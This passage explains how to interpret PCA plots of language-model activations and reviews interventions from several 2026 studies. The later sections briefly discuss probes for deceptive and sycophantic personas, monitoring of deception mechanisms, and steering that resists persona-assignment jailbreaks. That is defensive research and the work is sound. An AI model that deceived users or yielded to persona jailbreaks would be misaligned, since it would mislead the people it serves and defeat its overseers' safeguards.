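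An outlier is easy to miss when a figure crops the axes, but the singular value decomposition makes it easier to spot. The squared entries of each column of *U* add up to 1, so each squared entry is one prompt's share of that component's variance. With 40 prompts the average share is 2.5 per cent, and in the example the long vector accounts for 97.5 per cent of the variance on PC1. The heat map is much less sensitive to the outlier, because cosine similarity discards norm. After centring, the outlier appears as one row and column with values of about −0.24, and the rest of the map hardly changes.

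If a prompt has a very large share, the remedy is to read it, decode its last token, and refit PCA without it. Removing a prompt only because it spoils the plot is harder to justify, since its unusual activation may be the most interesting one in the set. A report should mention the prompt whether or not the plot includes it.

### Untrained networks

The most basic control is to run the same analysis on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

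The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer, using random weights instead of trained ones. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and its activations were averaged over the tokens. The scores on each principal component at each layer were then correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the usual level of 0.05, as expected, because testing ten components at each of 12 layers gives 120 correlations and about six should pass by chance. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests and states that these correlations are not expected to survive it. A researcher who looks through plots at every layer and keeps the one with the clearest separation is doing something similar without counting the tests.

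A simple probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and correcting for multiple tests wouldn't necessarily change that. This is probably because a random network still carries information about its input. Each word has its own random starting vector, so an average over the tokens depends on which words the review contains, and words like "awful" predict sentiment without any understanding of the sentence. Random attention also mixes information from every earlier word into the last token's activations. Two groups of prompts with different vocabularies can therefore separate in a plot of an untrained model's activations.

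The control for a scatter plot is the same plot made with the same prompts and a model that has the same architecture but random weights. If the classes separate equally well in both models, the wording of the prompts is enough to explain the separation. Plots are hard to compare by eye, so it is better to compare a probe's accuracy on held-out prompts in the two models. In the paper's own test on probes, comparison with randomised networks eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

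*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this test a low bar. A trained model can separate two classes by topic when an untrained one may not, and the researcher may still mistake that for a separation between true and false statements. Randomising only some of the blocks shows which parts of the model the pattern depends on, and checking partly trained checkpoints shows when it appeared. The paper also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations, but this doesn't work as a control here because rotation changes neither the cosine similarities nor the PCA plot.

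## How colouring by label shapes the reading

PCA doesn't use the labels, so they don't affect where the dots lie in the plot. When the researcher colours the dots by label, the plot shows one hypothesis about the activations as well as a summary of them. Most readers see only the coloured version, so they can't tell how much of their impression comes from the positions and how much from the colours.

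### Three claims in one picture

Suppose the true statements are blue and on the left, and the false ones are orange and on the right. A reader will probably conclude three things at once:

1. The points form clusters, meaning dense groups with emptier space between them.
2. The clusters match the labels.
3. The label is what the model distinguishes.

Points can form clusters that don't match the labels. For example, when Marks and Tegmark took activations from the word before the full stop, some points clustered by that word, with true and false statements mixed together.

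Clusters can also match the labels perfectly when a different property separates them. If a researcher takes 20 puns from a joke website and 20 other sentences from a newspaper, the two groups may separate because the jokes are shorter, more informal or full of exclamation marks, even though the labels only record whether each sentence is a pun.

The third claim can be true even if the first two are false. For example, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network that answered its hard question perfectly, but its leading principal components barely reflected the answer.

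### Classes are not clusters

Visualisation researchers call a set of points that share a label a "class". In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) list the ways in which classes and clusters can fail to match. One class may split into several clusters, or several classes may share one. Two classes may also be separable with no gap between them. Labels often come from outside the data, for example from human annotators, so the points need not group by label.

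In *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019) illustrate adjacent classes by plotting the heights and weights of 400 people, with different symbols for men and women. The two classes occupy different parts of the plot but overlap in the middle, and without the symbols the points look like a single cloud. A standard clustering algorithm put all but two stray points in one cluster.

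Two classes can be quite far apart before a gap appears between them. If they are equally large and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has a single peak until their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two standard deviations, a line halfway between the averages puts 84 per cent of the points on the correct side. Colouring these points by label would show two fairly distinct groups in what would look like a single group in grey.

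The projection can make the match between classes and clusters look better or worse than it is. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that when expected clusters are missing from a plot, either the data doesn't contain them or the projection has lost them. To tell which, it looks at each point's neighbours before the projection. Precision is the share of those neighbours that have the point's label, and recall is the share of points with that label that are among its neighbours. The method was designed for t-SNE and UMAP, but one can count an activation's neighbours in the same way. If most of them share its label before the projection but not in the plot, the projection has lost the grouping.

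### What people see in grey and in colour

Viewers of a grey plot can judge clusters only by gaps and density, but when the dots are coloured, it matters more whether neighbouring dots have the same colour. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which the average share of same-class neighbours best predicted how separate people judged coloured classes to be. That share can be high even when there is no gap between the classes, as with height and weight. For monochrome plots, *ClustMe* (Abbas, Aupetit and colleagues, 2019) presents a separate measure, built from the judgements of 34 people who said whether each of 1,000 plots contained one cluster or more than one.

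Even when all the points are grey, people's judgements of the clusters are only moderately reliable. In *HPSCAN* (2023), agreement was close to 80 per cent among people who marked the clusters in scatter plots. It was 81 per cent in another collection, where 18 people marked 60 plots. One person's count of the clusters therefore isn't enough when the gap between them is faint.

Earlier plots and prior beliefs also affect what people see. In five studies, Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair (*Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, 2017) found that under certain circumstances people judged the separation in the same scatter plot differently depending on which plots they had seen before. A researcher who looks through a model's layers in order has already seen other plots when judging each one after the first. Wang, Borland and colleagues (*Contextualization or Rationalization?*, 2026)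 found that people's causal beliefs influenced which pattern they found most salient in an ambiguous chart. Neither result concerns activations, but a researcher who expects true and false statements to separate is in a similar position.

Colour itself may have little effect on some judgements. In *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots* (2020), participants compared the density of regions in multicoloured plots and in dark grey plots. They rated the effect of colour as slight, at 2.03 on a five-point scale, though people aren't always aware of such effects. The main experiment still used only one colour.

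The simplest precaution is to examine the plot before colouring it by label. The analyst draws all the points in dark grey, with equal units on both axes, and writes down how many groups there are and which prompts belong to each before adding the labels. It's better still to have two or three people who don't know the labels identify the groups.

A significance test can't confirm two groups that someone found by eye in the same points. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) describe testing them this way as a post hoc fallacy in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. If someone cuts a single normal cloud of 40 points down the middle, the cut alone puts the averages of the halves about 2.6 within-group standard deviations apart and gives a *t* statistic above 8.

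### One plot, six colourings

Imagine a set of 40 prompts. Each contains a statement about a capital city or an animal, followed by "True or false?", and half the statements are true. The grey plot shows a clump of 19 points on the left, another of 19 on the right, and two stray points at the bottom. Here is what six colourings of the same dots might show:

| Coloured by | What appears |
|---|---|
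| Assigned label | On the right, 17 true and 2 false. On the left, 17 false and 2 true |
| Model's answer | All 19 on the right are "True", all 19 on the left "False" |
| Topic | In both clumps, capitals are above animals |
| Prompt length | In both clumps, longer prompts are higher up |
| Norm | In both clumps, larger norms are higher up |
| Final token | One colour, except for the two stray points |

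Someone who stopped at the assigned label would report that truth separates 34 of the 38 points in the clumps, and would probably put the other four down to noise. The second colouring shows that these four are the statements the model gets wrong, and that all four lie with the model's answer. Only these points can decide between the two explanations, since label and answer agree for the other 34. (As with the cones, the left-right axis might still reflect either what the model takes to be true or just the word it is about to write.)

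The vertical axis is harder to interpret because the statements about capitals in this set are also longer and have larger norms, so topic, length and norm explain it equally well. Separating topic from length would take new prompts, such as short statements about capitals and long ones about animals. Separating out norm would take scaled activations.

Colouring the points by final token shows that the two stray prompts end in a space after the question mark. This is an extraction mistake, so the researcher should correct those prompts and run the model again. The other 38 prompts all end in the same token, so its identity can't explain any differences among them.

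Recolouring takes a minute per property, and most of the properties are already in the saved data. But it only tests properties the researcher has thought of. If the true statements came from an encyclopaedia and the false ones from a colleague, and nobody recorded the source, recolouring won't show that the two groups differ in source.

### Choosing the view by the colours

PCA doesn't use the labels, but the researcher usually does when choosing which PCA plot to publish. A 32-layer model gives 33 sets of activations for each token position. Six components can be paired in 15 ways, so three candidate positions give 1,485 possible plots of the same prompts. The researcher may look through these and keep the one in which the colours separate best.

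Choosing the layer whose plot best separates the labels makes the classes look further apart, even when the labels are random. For 40 prompts with random labels, 20 of each, the median distance between the two class averages in a single plot of PC1 and PC2 is 0.37, with each axis measured in units of its standard deviation. If the researcher takes the best of 33 layers and the layers are independent, the median rises to 0.88. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure is somewhere in between, but searching over positions and pairs of components as well raises it.

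The choice of dataset can have a larger effect, because it changes the points themselves. A researcher may drop a topic in which the colours mix, remove a few prompts as ambiguous after seeing where they fall on the plot, or reword prompts until the plot looks clean. Each step may be justified, but together they can produce a separation that would not appear with a fresh set of prompts.

It is sensible to look for the layer that separates the two groups most clearly, as students are asked to do in Northeastern's pun exercise, but a plot chosen this way needs a test that accounts for the search. One can fix the layer in advance, or choose it using half the prompts and then plot the other half on the same axes. Showing a small panel for every layer also lets readers see whether the separation lasts for ten layers or appears in only one.

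### Sixteen standard deviations from noise

The labels have the most influence when the researcher uses them to compute the axis. For example, a researcher could generate 40 vectors of width 2,560 whose entries are independent random numbers with variance 1, assign 20 of them at random to each of two classes, and project them all onto the difference between the class averages. Any difference between these classes is due to chance.

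Each entry of a class average has variance 1/20, so each entry of the difference has variance 1/10, and the norm of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2560}{10}} = 16$$

The two averages are therefore 16 apart along this direction, and the projections within each class have a standard deviation of about 1. The plot shows two tight groups separated by about 16 standard deviations, far more than any real property is likely to produce.

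The separation arises because the axis was computed from the same vectors that are projected onto it. Each vector makes up a twentieth of its own class's average, and in 2,560 dimensions that is enough to move its projection 8 units towards its own side. A new vector is not included in either average, so its projection is centred on zero whichever class it belongs to, and classifying new vectors by this axis is no better than chance.

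For *n* vectors in two equal classes, the general formula is

$$\text{separation} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

where *D* is the number of dimensions. For real activations, *D* is roughly the participation ratio of the population they come from. With a ratio of 50 and 40 prompts, random labels still give about 2.2 standard deviations, enough to put 87 per cent of the points on the correct side of a line.

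Biologists have run into this problem with real data. Course slides from CUSO (2015), a Swiss university programme, show 48 wasps in four groups, with 40 measurements of gene activity plotted on the two axes that best separate the groups. *Making inference using data plots, with application to ecological statistics* (Cook, 2020) describes the same case and the biologists' published conclusion that one group, the gynes (future queens), had the most divergent gene activity. Cook showed an audience the real plot among others made with shuffled labels, and guessed that nobody had picked it out. *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2015) covers the general problem of few cases and many variables.

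Reducing the data with PCA before looking for the best axes shrinks the problem, though Cook says it removes it. Cook's wasp example keeps 12 components. By the formula, 12 dimensions and 40 prompts still leave a chance separation of about 1.1 standard deviations. An ordinary plot of PC1 and PC2 is much safer because its axes don't depend on the labels.

### Shuffling the labels

To find out how much separation chance would produce, one can keep the activations and shuffle the labels:

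1. Choose a measure of separation, such as the distance between the class averages in the plot, and compute it for the real labels.
2. Reassign the labels at random, keeping the number in each class, and repeat every step that used the labels. If the researcher chose the best of 33 layers, each shuffle gets its own best layer. If the axis is a difference of averages, each shuffle gets its own axis.
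3. Do this 999 times and count the shuffles that separate at least as well as the real labels. If there are *b* of them, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/1000.

In the noise example, every shuffle gives about 16 standard deviations, so the real labels no longer look special.

When several prompts are rewordings of the same statement, a shuffle test should give them all the same label. Suppose the 40 prompts are eight statements in five wordings each, with four true statements and four false. The activations will probably form eight clusters, one per statement, so the prompts are closer to eight observations than to 40. The real labels give each cluster a single colour, while shuffling prompt by prompt mixes the colours within clusters. The real labels will therefore tend to separate better than the shuffled ones even if truth has no effect on the activations. Shuffling by statement avoids this, but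 it limits how small the p-value can be. There are 70 ways to choose which four statements are labelled true, and swapping the two colours doesn't change the separation, so only 35 are distinct and the p-value can't go below about 0.03.

If each family contains both labels, as when every true statement has a false counterpart, the shuffle should swap labels at random within each pair. Buja and colleagues apply the same logic to wage data with between one and thirteen measurements per person. They shuffle the group labels between people and keep each person's measurements together.

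Shuffling the labels tests whether they are related to the activations, but not why. If all the true statements are shorter than the false ones, shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with truth, so a plot that shows only length will easily pass the test. The rival colourings are still needed to catch such cases.

### Hiding the real plot among shuffled ones

Any single measure of separation can miss a pattern that a person would notice, such as one class forming a ring around the other. Buja and colleagues therefore propose using a viewer's judgement as the measure, in a procedure they call the line-up. The analyst makes 19 plots with shuffled labels, inserts the real plot at a random position, and asks someone who hasn't seen it to pick the plot that differs most. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot,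 so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

For a PCA plot at a fixed layer, all 20 panels show the same dots in the same places, and only the colours differ. Comparing the panels therefore directly tests what colouring adds. The shuffles follow the same rules for families as before.

Researchers can test themselves with a line-up, but only once per plot, because afterwards they will recognise the real one. Several independent viewers give stronger evidence. If *K* people take part and *k* of them pick the real plot, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with *K* trials and a success rate of 1/20 is at least *k*. (The paper prints the inequality in reverse, but its example, in which everyone picks correctly, fits this version.) Two correct choices out of five give a p-value of 0.023, and three give 0.001. Cook's group used several sets of shuffled plots and showed each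 observer only one line-up, which keeps one oddly shaped decoy from misleading everybody.

The wording of the question also matters. Buja and colleagues ask whether it would be better to call their groups 1, 2 and 3 than to tell viewers that the groups are based on race. The same question applies to the labels "true" and "false".

Their example used 72 leukaemia cases of three types, with 3,571 gene measurements each. Most of the plots with shuffled labels also showed separate classes. The real plot showed the clearest separation, so there was probably a real difference between the types. But a reader who saw only that plot could not have known how weak the separation alone was as evidence.

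In a gentler version, called the Rorschach after the inkblot test, the analyst looks at shuffled plots and counts the patterns that seem real. Ten minutes of this before seeing the first real plot is good training, but to measure the error rate properly, the analyst must not know whether the real plot is among the shuffled ones.

### Separation scores and held-out accuracy

A caption that says the classes "separate clearly" should come with a number. The most common is the silhouette. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other points in its class and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other class. The point's silhouette is

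$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score is the average over all points. It is near 1 for compact, distant classes, near 0 for classes that mix, and negative if points are closer to another class than to their own.

The eight activations from the earlier sections show how the score behaves. The label can depend on the sign of the second, third or fourth entry:

| Entry that carries the label | Silhouette, all dimensions | Silhouette, plot | Same label among 3 nearest, all dimensions |
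|---|---|---|---|
| Second (±3) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Third (±1) | −0.03 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Fourth (±0.5) | −0.18 | −0.25 | 33% |

A linear boundary separates the classes perfectly in all three cases, but the classes form clusters only in the second. Silhouette scores and neighbour counts measure this clustering, so they are poor measures of whether the activations contain the label.

A moderately high silhouette doesn't prove that clusters exist, either. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of height and weight, the classes scored 0.43 although no gap separated them, and the two groups an algorithm made by splitting the same points scored 0.53. In their artificial example of two classes in three clusters, the class labels scored 0.61 and the three clusters 0.75. So another grouping may fit better than the label even when the label's score looks good.

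Jeon and colleagues recommend comparing the score in the full space with the score in the plot for every pair of classes, since one pair may merge while another moves apart. A higher score in the plot indicates that the projection has exaggerated the separation, and a lower one that it has hidden some of it. This requires a score that is comparable between the two spaces, and the plain silhouette may not be when it is applied to activations. Suppose two classes are 4 standard deviations apart along one direction, and 99 other directions contain unrelated variation of the same size. Two points in the same class are about 14.1 apart and two in different classes about 14.7, so the silhouette is only 0.04. In a plot whose first axis is the separating direction, it is above 0.5. The separation in the plot is real, and the score is higher only because the plot leaves out 98 of the unrelated directions.

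A probe's accuracy on held-out prompts is a better check than a coloured plot on whether the activations contain the label. Related prompts have to stay together in either the training set or the test set, and the layer has to be chosen using only the training prompts. On the noise vectors, the probe would score about 50 per cent, whatever the plot looked like. The test set also needs to be large enough to distinguish the probe from guessing. With 40 held-out prompts, the accuracy from guessing has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so a score of 60 per cent could easily be chance.

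Reporting the silhouette in both the plot and the full space, along with the held-out accuracy, lets a reader distinguish several cases. High accuracy with a low silhouette suggests that the label is present but doesn't form clusters. A high silhouette in the plot with accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that the researcher chose the axes or the layer to fit the labels.

### Continuous scales and hidden dots

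Norm, prompt length and the probability of "True" are continuous, so splitting them at the median into two colours can make a gradual change look like a boundary. A scale that runs steadily from light to dark avoids this. For a quantity with a meaningful zero, such as the score for "True" minus the score for "False", a better scale uses one hue for negative values, another for positive values, and a neutral colour at zero. One extreme value can take up most of the scale and leave the other points almost the same shade, so it helps to check the range or colour by rank.

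When dots overlap, the class drawn last can hide the other, as in the plot of the eight activations. Drawing the points in random order fixes this. Smaller or partly transparent dots also help, though *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) notes that low opacity makes density easier to judge and outliers harder to find. The survey also describes a method that assigns colours to make the classes in a scatter plot look as distinct as possible. This method is useful on a map of known categories but unsuitable for judging whether the classes are distinct in the first place.

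## Does the model use what the plot shows?

Shuffled labels and held-out probes can show that activations contain information about a label, but not that the model uses it, because the direction that separates the points may have no effect on later layers.

### Four steps from "these points separate"

To get from "these points separate" to "the model represents this property", a researcher has to take four steps, and each has a rival explanation:

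| Step | What may be true instead | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The separation is real | Chance, or a search over layers and axes | Shuffle the labels and repeat the search |
| It is due to the property | Length, wording or the predicted token differs too | Recolour the points, add prompts that break the link |
| It holds on new inputs | It belongs to one template or dataset | Test a probe on other datasets |
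| Changing it changes behaviour | The information is there but unused | Intervene |

Passing the last step doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. For example, Yu and colleagues used truth cones to switch the models' answers, but the cones may represent only the reply "Yes".

A study can also stop after the third step. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters (a spin doctor, for example), seven honest ones (a fact checker) and a default assistant. They averaged the layer 14 activations over each character's responses and ran PCA on the 16 averages. PC1 separated the deceptive characters cleanly from the honest ones, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked characters from two extremes.

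The more informative test used other people's datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The sycophancy test used a second set of characters. Mahadik and Skapars reduced each activation to its scores on the first three character components and trained probes on these scores. On most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. So the components capture something that isn't specific to the 16 characters. Mahadik and Skapars did no interventions, and it remains unclear whether the groupings they found are distinct states of the model or artefacts of how the axis was built.

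### What counts as a representation

Under a workable definition, a model represents a property in its activations if one can decode the property from them on new inputs and if changing the activations along the property's direction changes the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues' account of a concept direction requires both conditions.

Much of the probing literature treats decoding as enough, without requiring evidence that the model uses the decoded information. Lee and colleagues call this weaker finding "formation". The appropriate standard depends partly on the purpose. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it, and expect the two to be hard to tell apart. They point out that, for monitoring, a method that flags both can still help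 to catch the mechanisms that cause deception. Someone who wants to remove the deception, however, needs to know which of the two they have found.

Others hold the stricter view that a direction one can decode and steer may still not be a unit of the model's own computation. A model might use colour and shape separately, while a researcher finds a direction for "red square". Adding that direction would make the model behave as if it had seen a red square, so the direction would pass both parts of the definition.

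### Features of the activations, features of the model

The stricter view comes with an argument against studying activations in isolation. Some interpretability researchers contend that PCA and similar methods, applied to one layer at a time, tend to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations are whatever describes the set of vectors compactly. Features of the model are the quantities that its later computations work with. The argument has two premises:

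1. Some of the structure in a layer's activations plays no part in the model's computation.
2. Some of the structure of the computation isn't visible in any single layer's activations.

If both are true, a researcher needs information about how the model uses the activations before deciding how to divide them up.

Two neurons whose outputs add up to the absolute value of a number *x* can illustrate the first premise. The first neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise, and the next layer adds the two outputs. If *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, PC1 is the direction (1, −1)/√2 and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Each point's score on PC1 is *x*/√2, so colouring the points by the sign of *x* puts one colour on the left and the other on the right. A probe trained to predict the sign would classify new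 inputs perfectly. But because the next layer only adds the two outputs, its result depends entirely on PC2, and moving an activation along PC1 doesn't change it.

In real models, unused structure also comes from the inputs. These contain many regularities, and because an activation is a transformation of the input, it can preserve a regularity that the model has never learned to use. For example, if a model receives two numbers that always lie on some complicated curve but doesn't use the relationship between them, the curve will still appear in a plot.

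Colour and shape illustrate the second premise. Four objects (a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle) can be described with two colours and two shapes or with four combinations. A sparse autoencoder, a method that describes each activation using as few learned directions as possible, tends to learn the combinations, because each object then needs only one direction. Only the later layers show which description the model uses. In a related case, the answer to the hard question barely appeared in the leading components of Lampinen and colleagues' network.

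Several researchers have objected to this argument. One objection is that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a good place to start even if some of their structure is irrelevant. The argument's proponents accept that their examples don't prove the approach must fail.

Critics also object that a description can be useful even if it divides the right concepts differently from the model. They argue that models don't work in human terms anyway, so researchers have to translate, and "red square" is an acceptable translation as long as one can trace its effects. The proponents reply that the same argument would justify using the raw coordinates of the activations, which also contain everything but which nobody can read. They see working out the model's features from its later computations as the whole task, which this approach postpones. The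 critics answer that knowing a model has the concepts "red" and "square" is much better than having a list of 4,096 numbers. They seem to be right, and their point is the more relevant one for scatter plots, because people use these plots to show which properties are present and seldom to show how the model divides them.

A third objection is that interventions already solve the problem. If removing a direction changes the output as expected, the model was using it. The proponents agree that this is some evidence, but ask how anyone knows what the output should be after a perfect edit, or whether the direction is the one the model uses or just has a high cosine similarity with it. They also concede that transcoders and crosscoders, two newer methods that analyze several layers together, have the same problem in their basic form. If a layer only rotates the activations, the unused curve will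 appear both before and after that layer.

The argument shows that the fourth step is necessary, not that a given plot is wrong. Three studies from 2026 included that step after drawing a plot.

### The Assistant Axis: PCA on characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They used five sets of instructions and 240 questions, for 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, they computed one vector from the full responses and another from the partial ones, if there were at least ten of that kind. Each vector is the average activation over all response tokens at a middle layer, rather than the activation at the last token.

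That left 377 to 463 vectors per model. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 per cent of their variance, which suggests that characters differ in only a few ways. But on 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components explained 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

Averaging accounts for much of the difference. If the role explains 5 per cent of the variance among single responses and the rest is unrelated to it, averaging over 1,200 responses divides the unrelated variance by 1,200, and the role then explains 98 per cent of the variance among the averages. With ten responses it would explain 34 per cent. The 70 per cent figure therefore describes how the averages for different characters differ, and is little guide to how much of an ordinary activation relates to character.

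PC1 ran from fantastical roles such as bard and leviathan to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the three models ordered the roles along it very similarly (correlations above 0.92). The average for the model's default behaviour, which wasn't used to fit the components, was 3 per cent of the roles' range from one end of PC1. On the other nine components examined, it was 27 to 50 per cent from the nearer end. One possible confound is that the set included both full role-play and partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI. Some of the variance along PC1 may come from that difference.

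Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis for most of their interventions. They computed it by subtracting the average of the full role-play vectors from the default average. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in every model. PC1 worked equally well when they tried it, but they recommend the Assistant Axis because PC1 is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in another model.

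Adding the vector changed the models' behaviour in both directions. Steering away from the Assistant end made models that had been told to act as a character such as a debugger stop describing themselves as language models and start inventing names and careers. When steered towards that end, models resisted jailbreaks that work by assigning a harmful persona, which had succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time without steering.

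A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes an activation only if its projection on the axis is too low:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v^\top h-\tau,\;0)$$

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, capping raises a projection of 2 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. With $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in the role experiment, capping 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

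The axis therefore meets both parts of the definition, but what it represents is less certain than its name suggests. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards, so the axis doesn't measure harmfulness. The base version of Gemma gave nearly identical components when it read the chat version's responses, and Lu and colleagues infer that the axes come from the original training text. But since both models processed the same responses, the components could also describe the responses, as the first premise of the activation-space argument would predict. Steering is better evidence. Adding the axis made base models describe supportive professions, such as therapist, more often when completing "My job is to", so they use the direction too.

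### Comic panels: a plot and an intervention about different things

The match between plot and intervention is weaker than it first appears in *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026). *Gaze Heads* studies Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images as well as text. Given a strip of six comic panels, each marked with a random letter, the model had to name the letter on a specified panel, such as the third.

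The plot shows 3,000 activations per layer, taken at the prompt's colon token for questions about each of the six positions in 500 strips. The colours for the six positions overlapped up to about layer 15, formed six clusters in order from panel 1 to panel 6 in layers 20 to 28, and merged again after layer 30. The silhouette score peaked at layer 23. Shared answers are unlikely to explain the clusters because the letters were random. However, the clusters could still reflect the position word in the question, such as "third", carried to the colon by attention, without any link to the picture.

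The intervention used the average difference, at each layer, between the activations for ordinary questions and for the same questions preceded by "Read the comic in reverse". Adding this difference at a single layer made the model count panels from the right, but only in layers 20 to 28. It also worked on free descriptions of the strip, 65 per cent of which then began with the last panel.

The plot shows which panel the question asks about, whereas the intervention changes the reading order, so the two results concern different properties. Gandikota and Bau nevertheless call the agreement between the layers converging evidence for a representation of position. A direct test would add the difference between the "second panel" and "fifth panel" averages and check whether the model gives the fifth panel's letter. The closest test they ran used directions built for all 720 possible reading orders.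 Reversal succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time and the other orders only about 40 per cent, although the model could follow any of them when told to in words.

Gandikota and Bau concluded that the model must select panels in some other way, and looked at its attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights and adds its output to the residual stream. They ranked the 1,152 heads by how much attention they paid to whichever panel the question named. The top 100 were concentrated in the same layers, 20 to 28. Forcing those heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe that panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Forcing every head to do so cut that rate to 0.9 per cent, because the output became nonsense.

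The scatter plot thus identified the right depth. But the most effective way to control the model's choice of panel was by changing where particular heads attend, which no plot of the activations at the colon could have shown.

### Injected concepts and ten clusters

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to testing its own plot. The researchers gave the model a prompt listing ten words and added a concept vector to the activation at one of the words, or at none. The model had to name the position of the altered word or answer "none". The prompt's text stayed the same regardless of where the vector was added, so the wording can't explain any difference in the last token's activations.

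Each point in the plots is the average of the last-token activations over 30 lists of words, for one of 100 concepts at one of ten positions. The plots show all 1,000 averages on three components. In Qwen3-4B, the ten positions largely overlapped at layer 23 and formed ten separate clusters at layer 24. The same change occurred at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 29 of Gemma 3 12B. Averaging makes the clusters tidier than single activations would be. But a clustering algorithm that formed its groups without position labels also recovered the positions much more accurately from the layer where the clusters separated onward, including on held-out trials. It did better than chance one layer earlier too, so the change was less sudden than the plots suggest.

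Zou and colleagues then found one or two heads in that layer, which they call router heads, whose outputs clustered by position while those of the other heads mostly didn't. They altered one word and forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different one. The table gives the model's answers, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions:

| Model | Position the heads attended to | Position actually altered | "None" |
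|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 30.8% |

Three of the six labellings put the labels in random order, so the heads select a position and not just a particular digit. This is good evidence that at least Qwen and Llama use the information behind the clusters.

The model doesn't always use what the plot shows. A separate group of 32 heads in earlier layers, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports any position. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their values from an unaltered run raised the share of "none" answers in Qwen from 37.7 to 81.5 per cent. Also supplying router outputs from an altered run lowered the share only to 76.3 per cent. The activations can therefore contain the position even when the model answers "none". Whether a model uses a representation may depend on the state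 of another part of the model, and an intervention tried in only one state can miss this dependence.

The study's accuracy figures are for the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test of a large vocabulary. The models found the altered word less often with less suitable concepts.

### What an intervention can still fail to show

The most common worry is that an edit pushes activations outside their normal range. Suppose true and false statements have projections of about 2 and −2 on some direction, and one neuron in a later MLP block responds only to projections above 10. Ordinary statements never activate this neuron, but adding 15 to a false statement's projection would, and the neuron's effect on the output would then look like an effect of truth. Adding 4 instead would move the projection to about 2, which is normal for a true statement.

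Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as long as the activation. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the cosine similarity between the activation before and after is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the added vector's relative length. That is 0.32 for a length of 3 and 0.16 for 6, so little of the original direction is left. To test whether size explained the result, they also added random vectors of the same length. The models then located the altered word in 0 to 6.7 per cent of trials and reported a change about as often as when there was none, which rules out size alone as the explanation. However, random vectors may be an easy control, because they mostly point in directions along which activations hardly vary and which may have little effect on later layers. Differences between the activations of unrelated prompts would be a harder control.

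A model's output often shows when an edit has gone too far. At extreme strengths, Lu and colleagues saw Llama and Gemma produce mystical, poetic prose, but it would be rash to conclude from this that such prose is the opposite of assistant behavior. Useful precautions are to compare the size of the edit with the natural distance between the classes, report results at several strengths, and check that unrelated abilities survive.

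Capping and patching keep more of the activation realistic, but they don't guarantee a realistic whole. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues combined gate outputs from an alteration at one position with router outputs from an alteration at another. Each half came from a real run, and the combination could not arise from any single alteration. (When the models reported a position, they mostly named the one from the router heads.)

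Even when the activations stay within range, the meaning of the direction remains uncertain, because adding the difference between two averages also adds any confound. The experiment therefore has to measure something that only the intended property would change.

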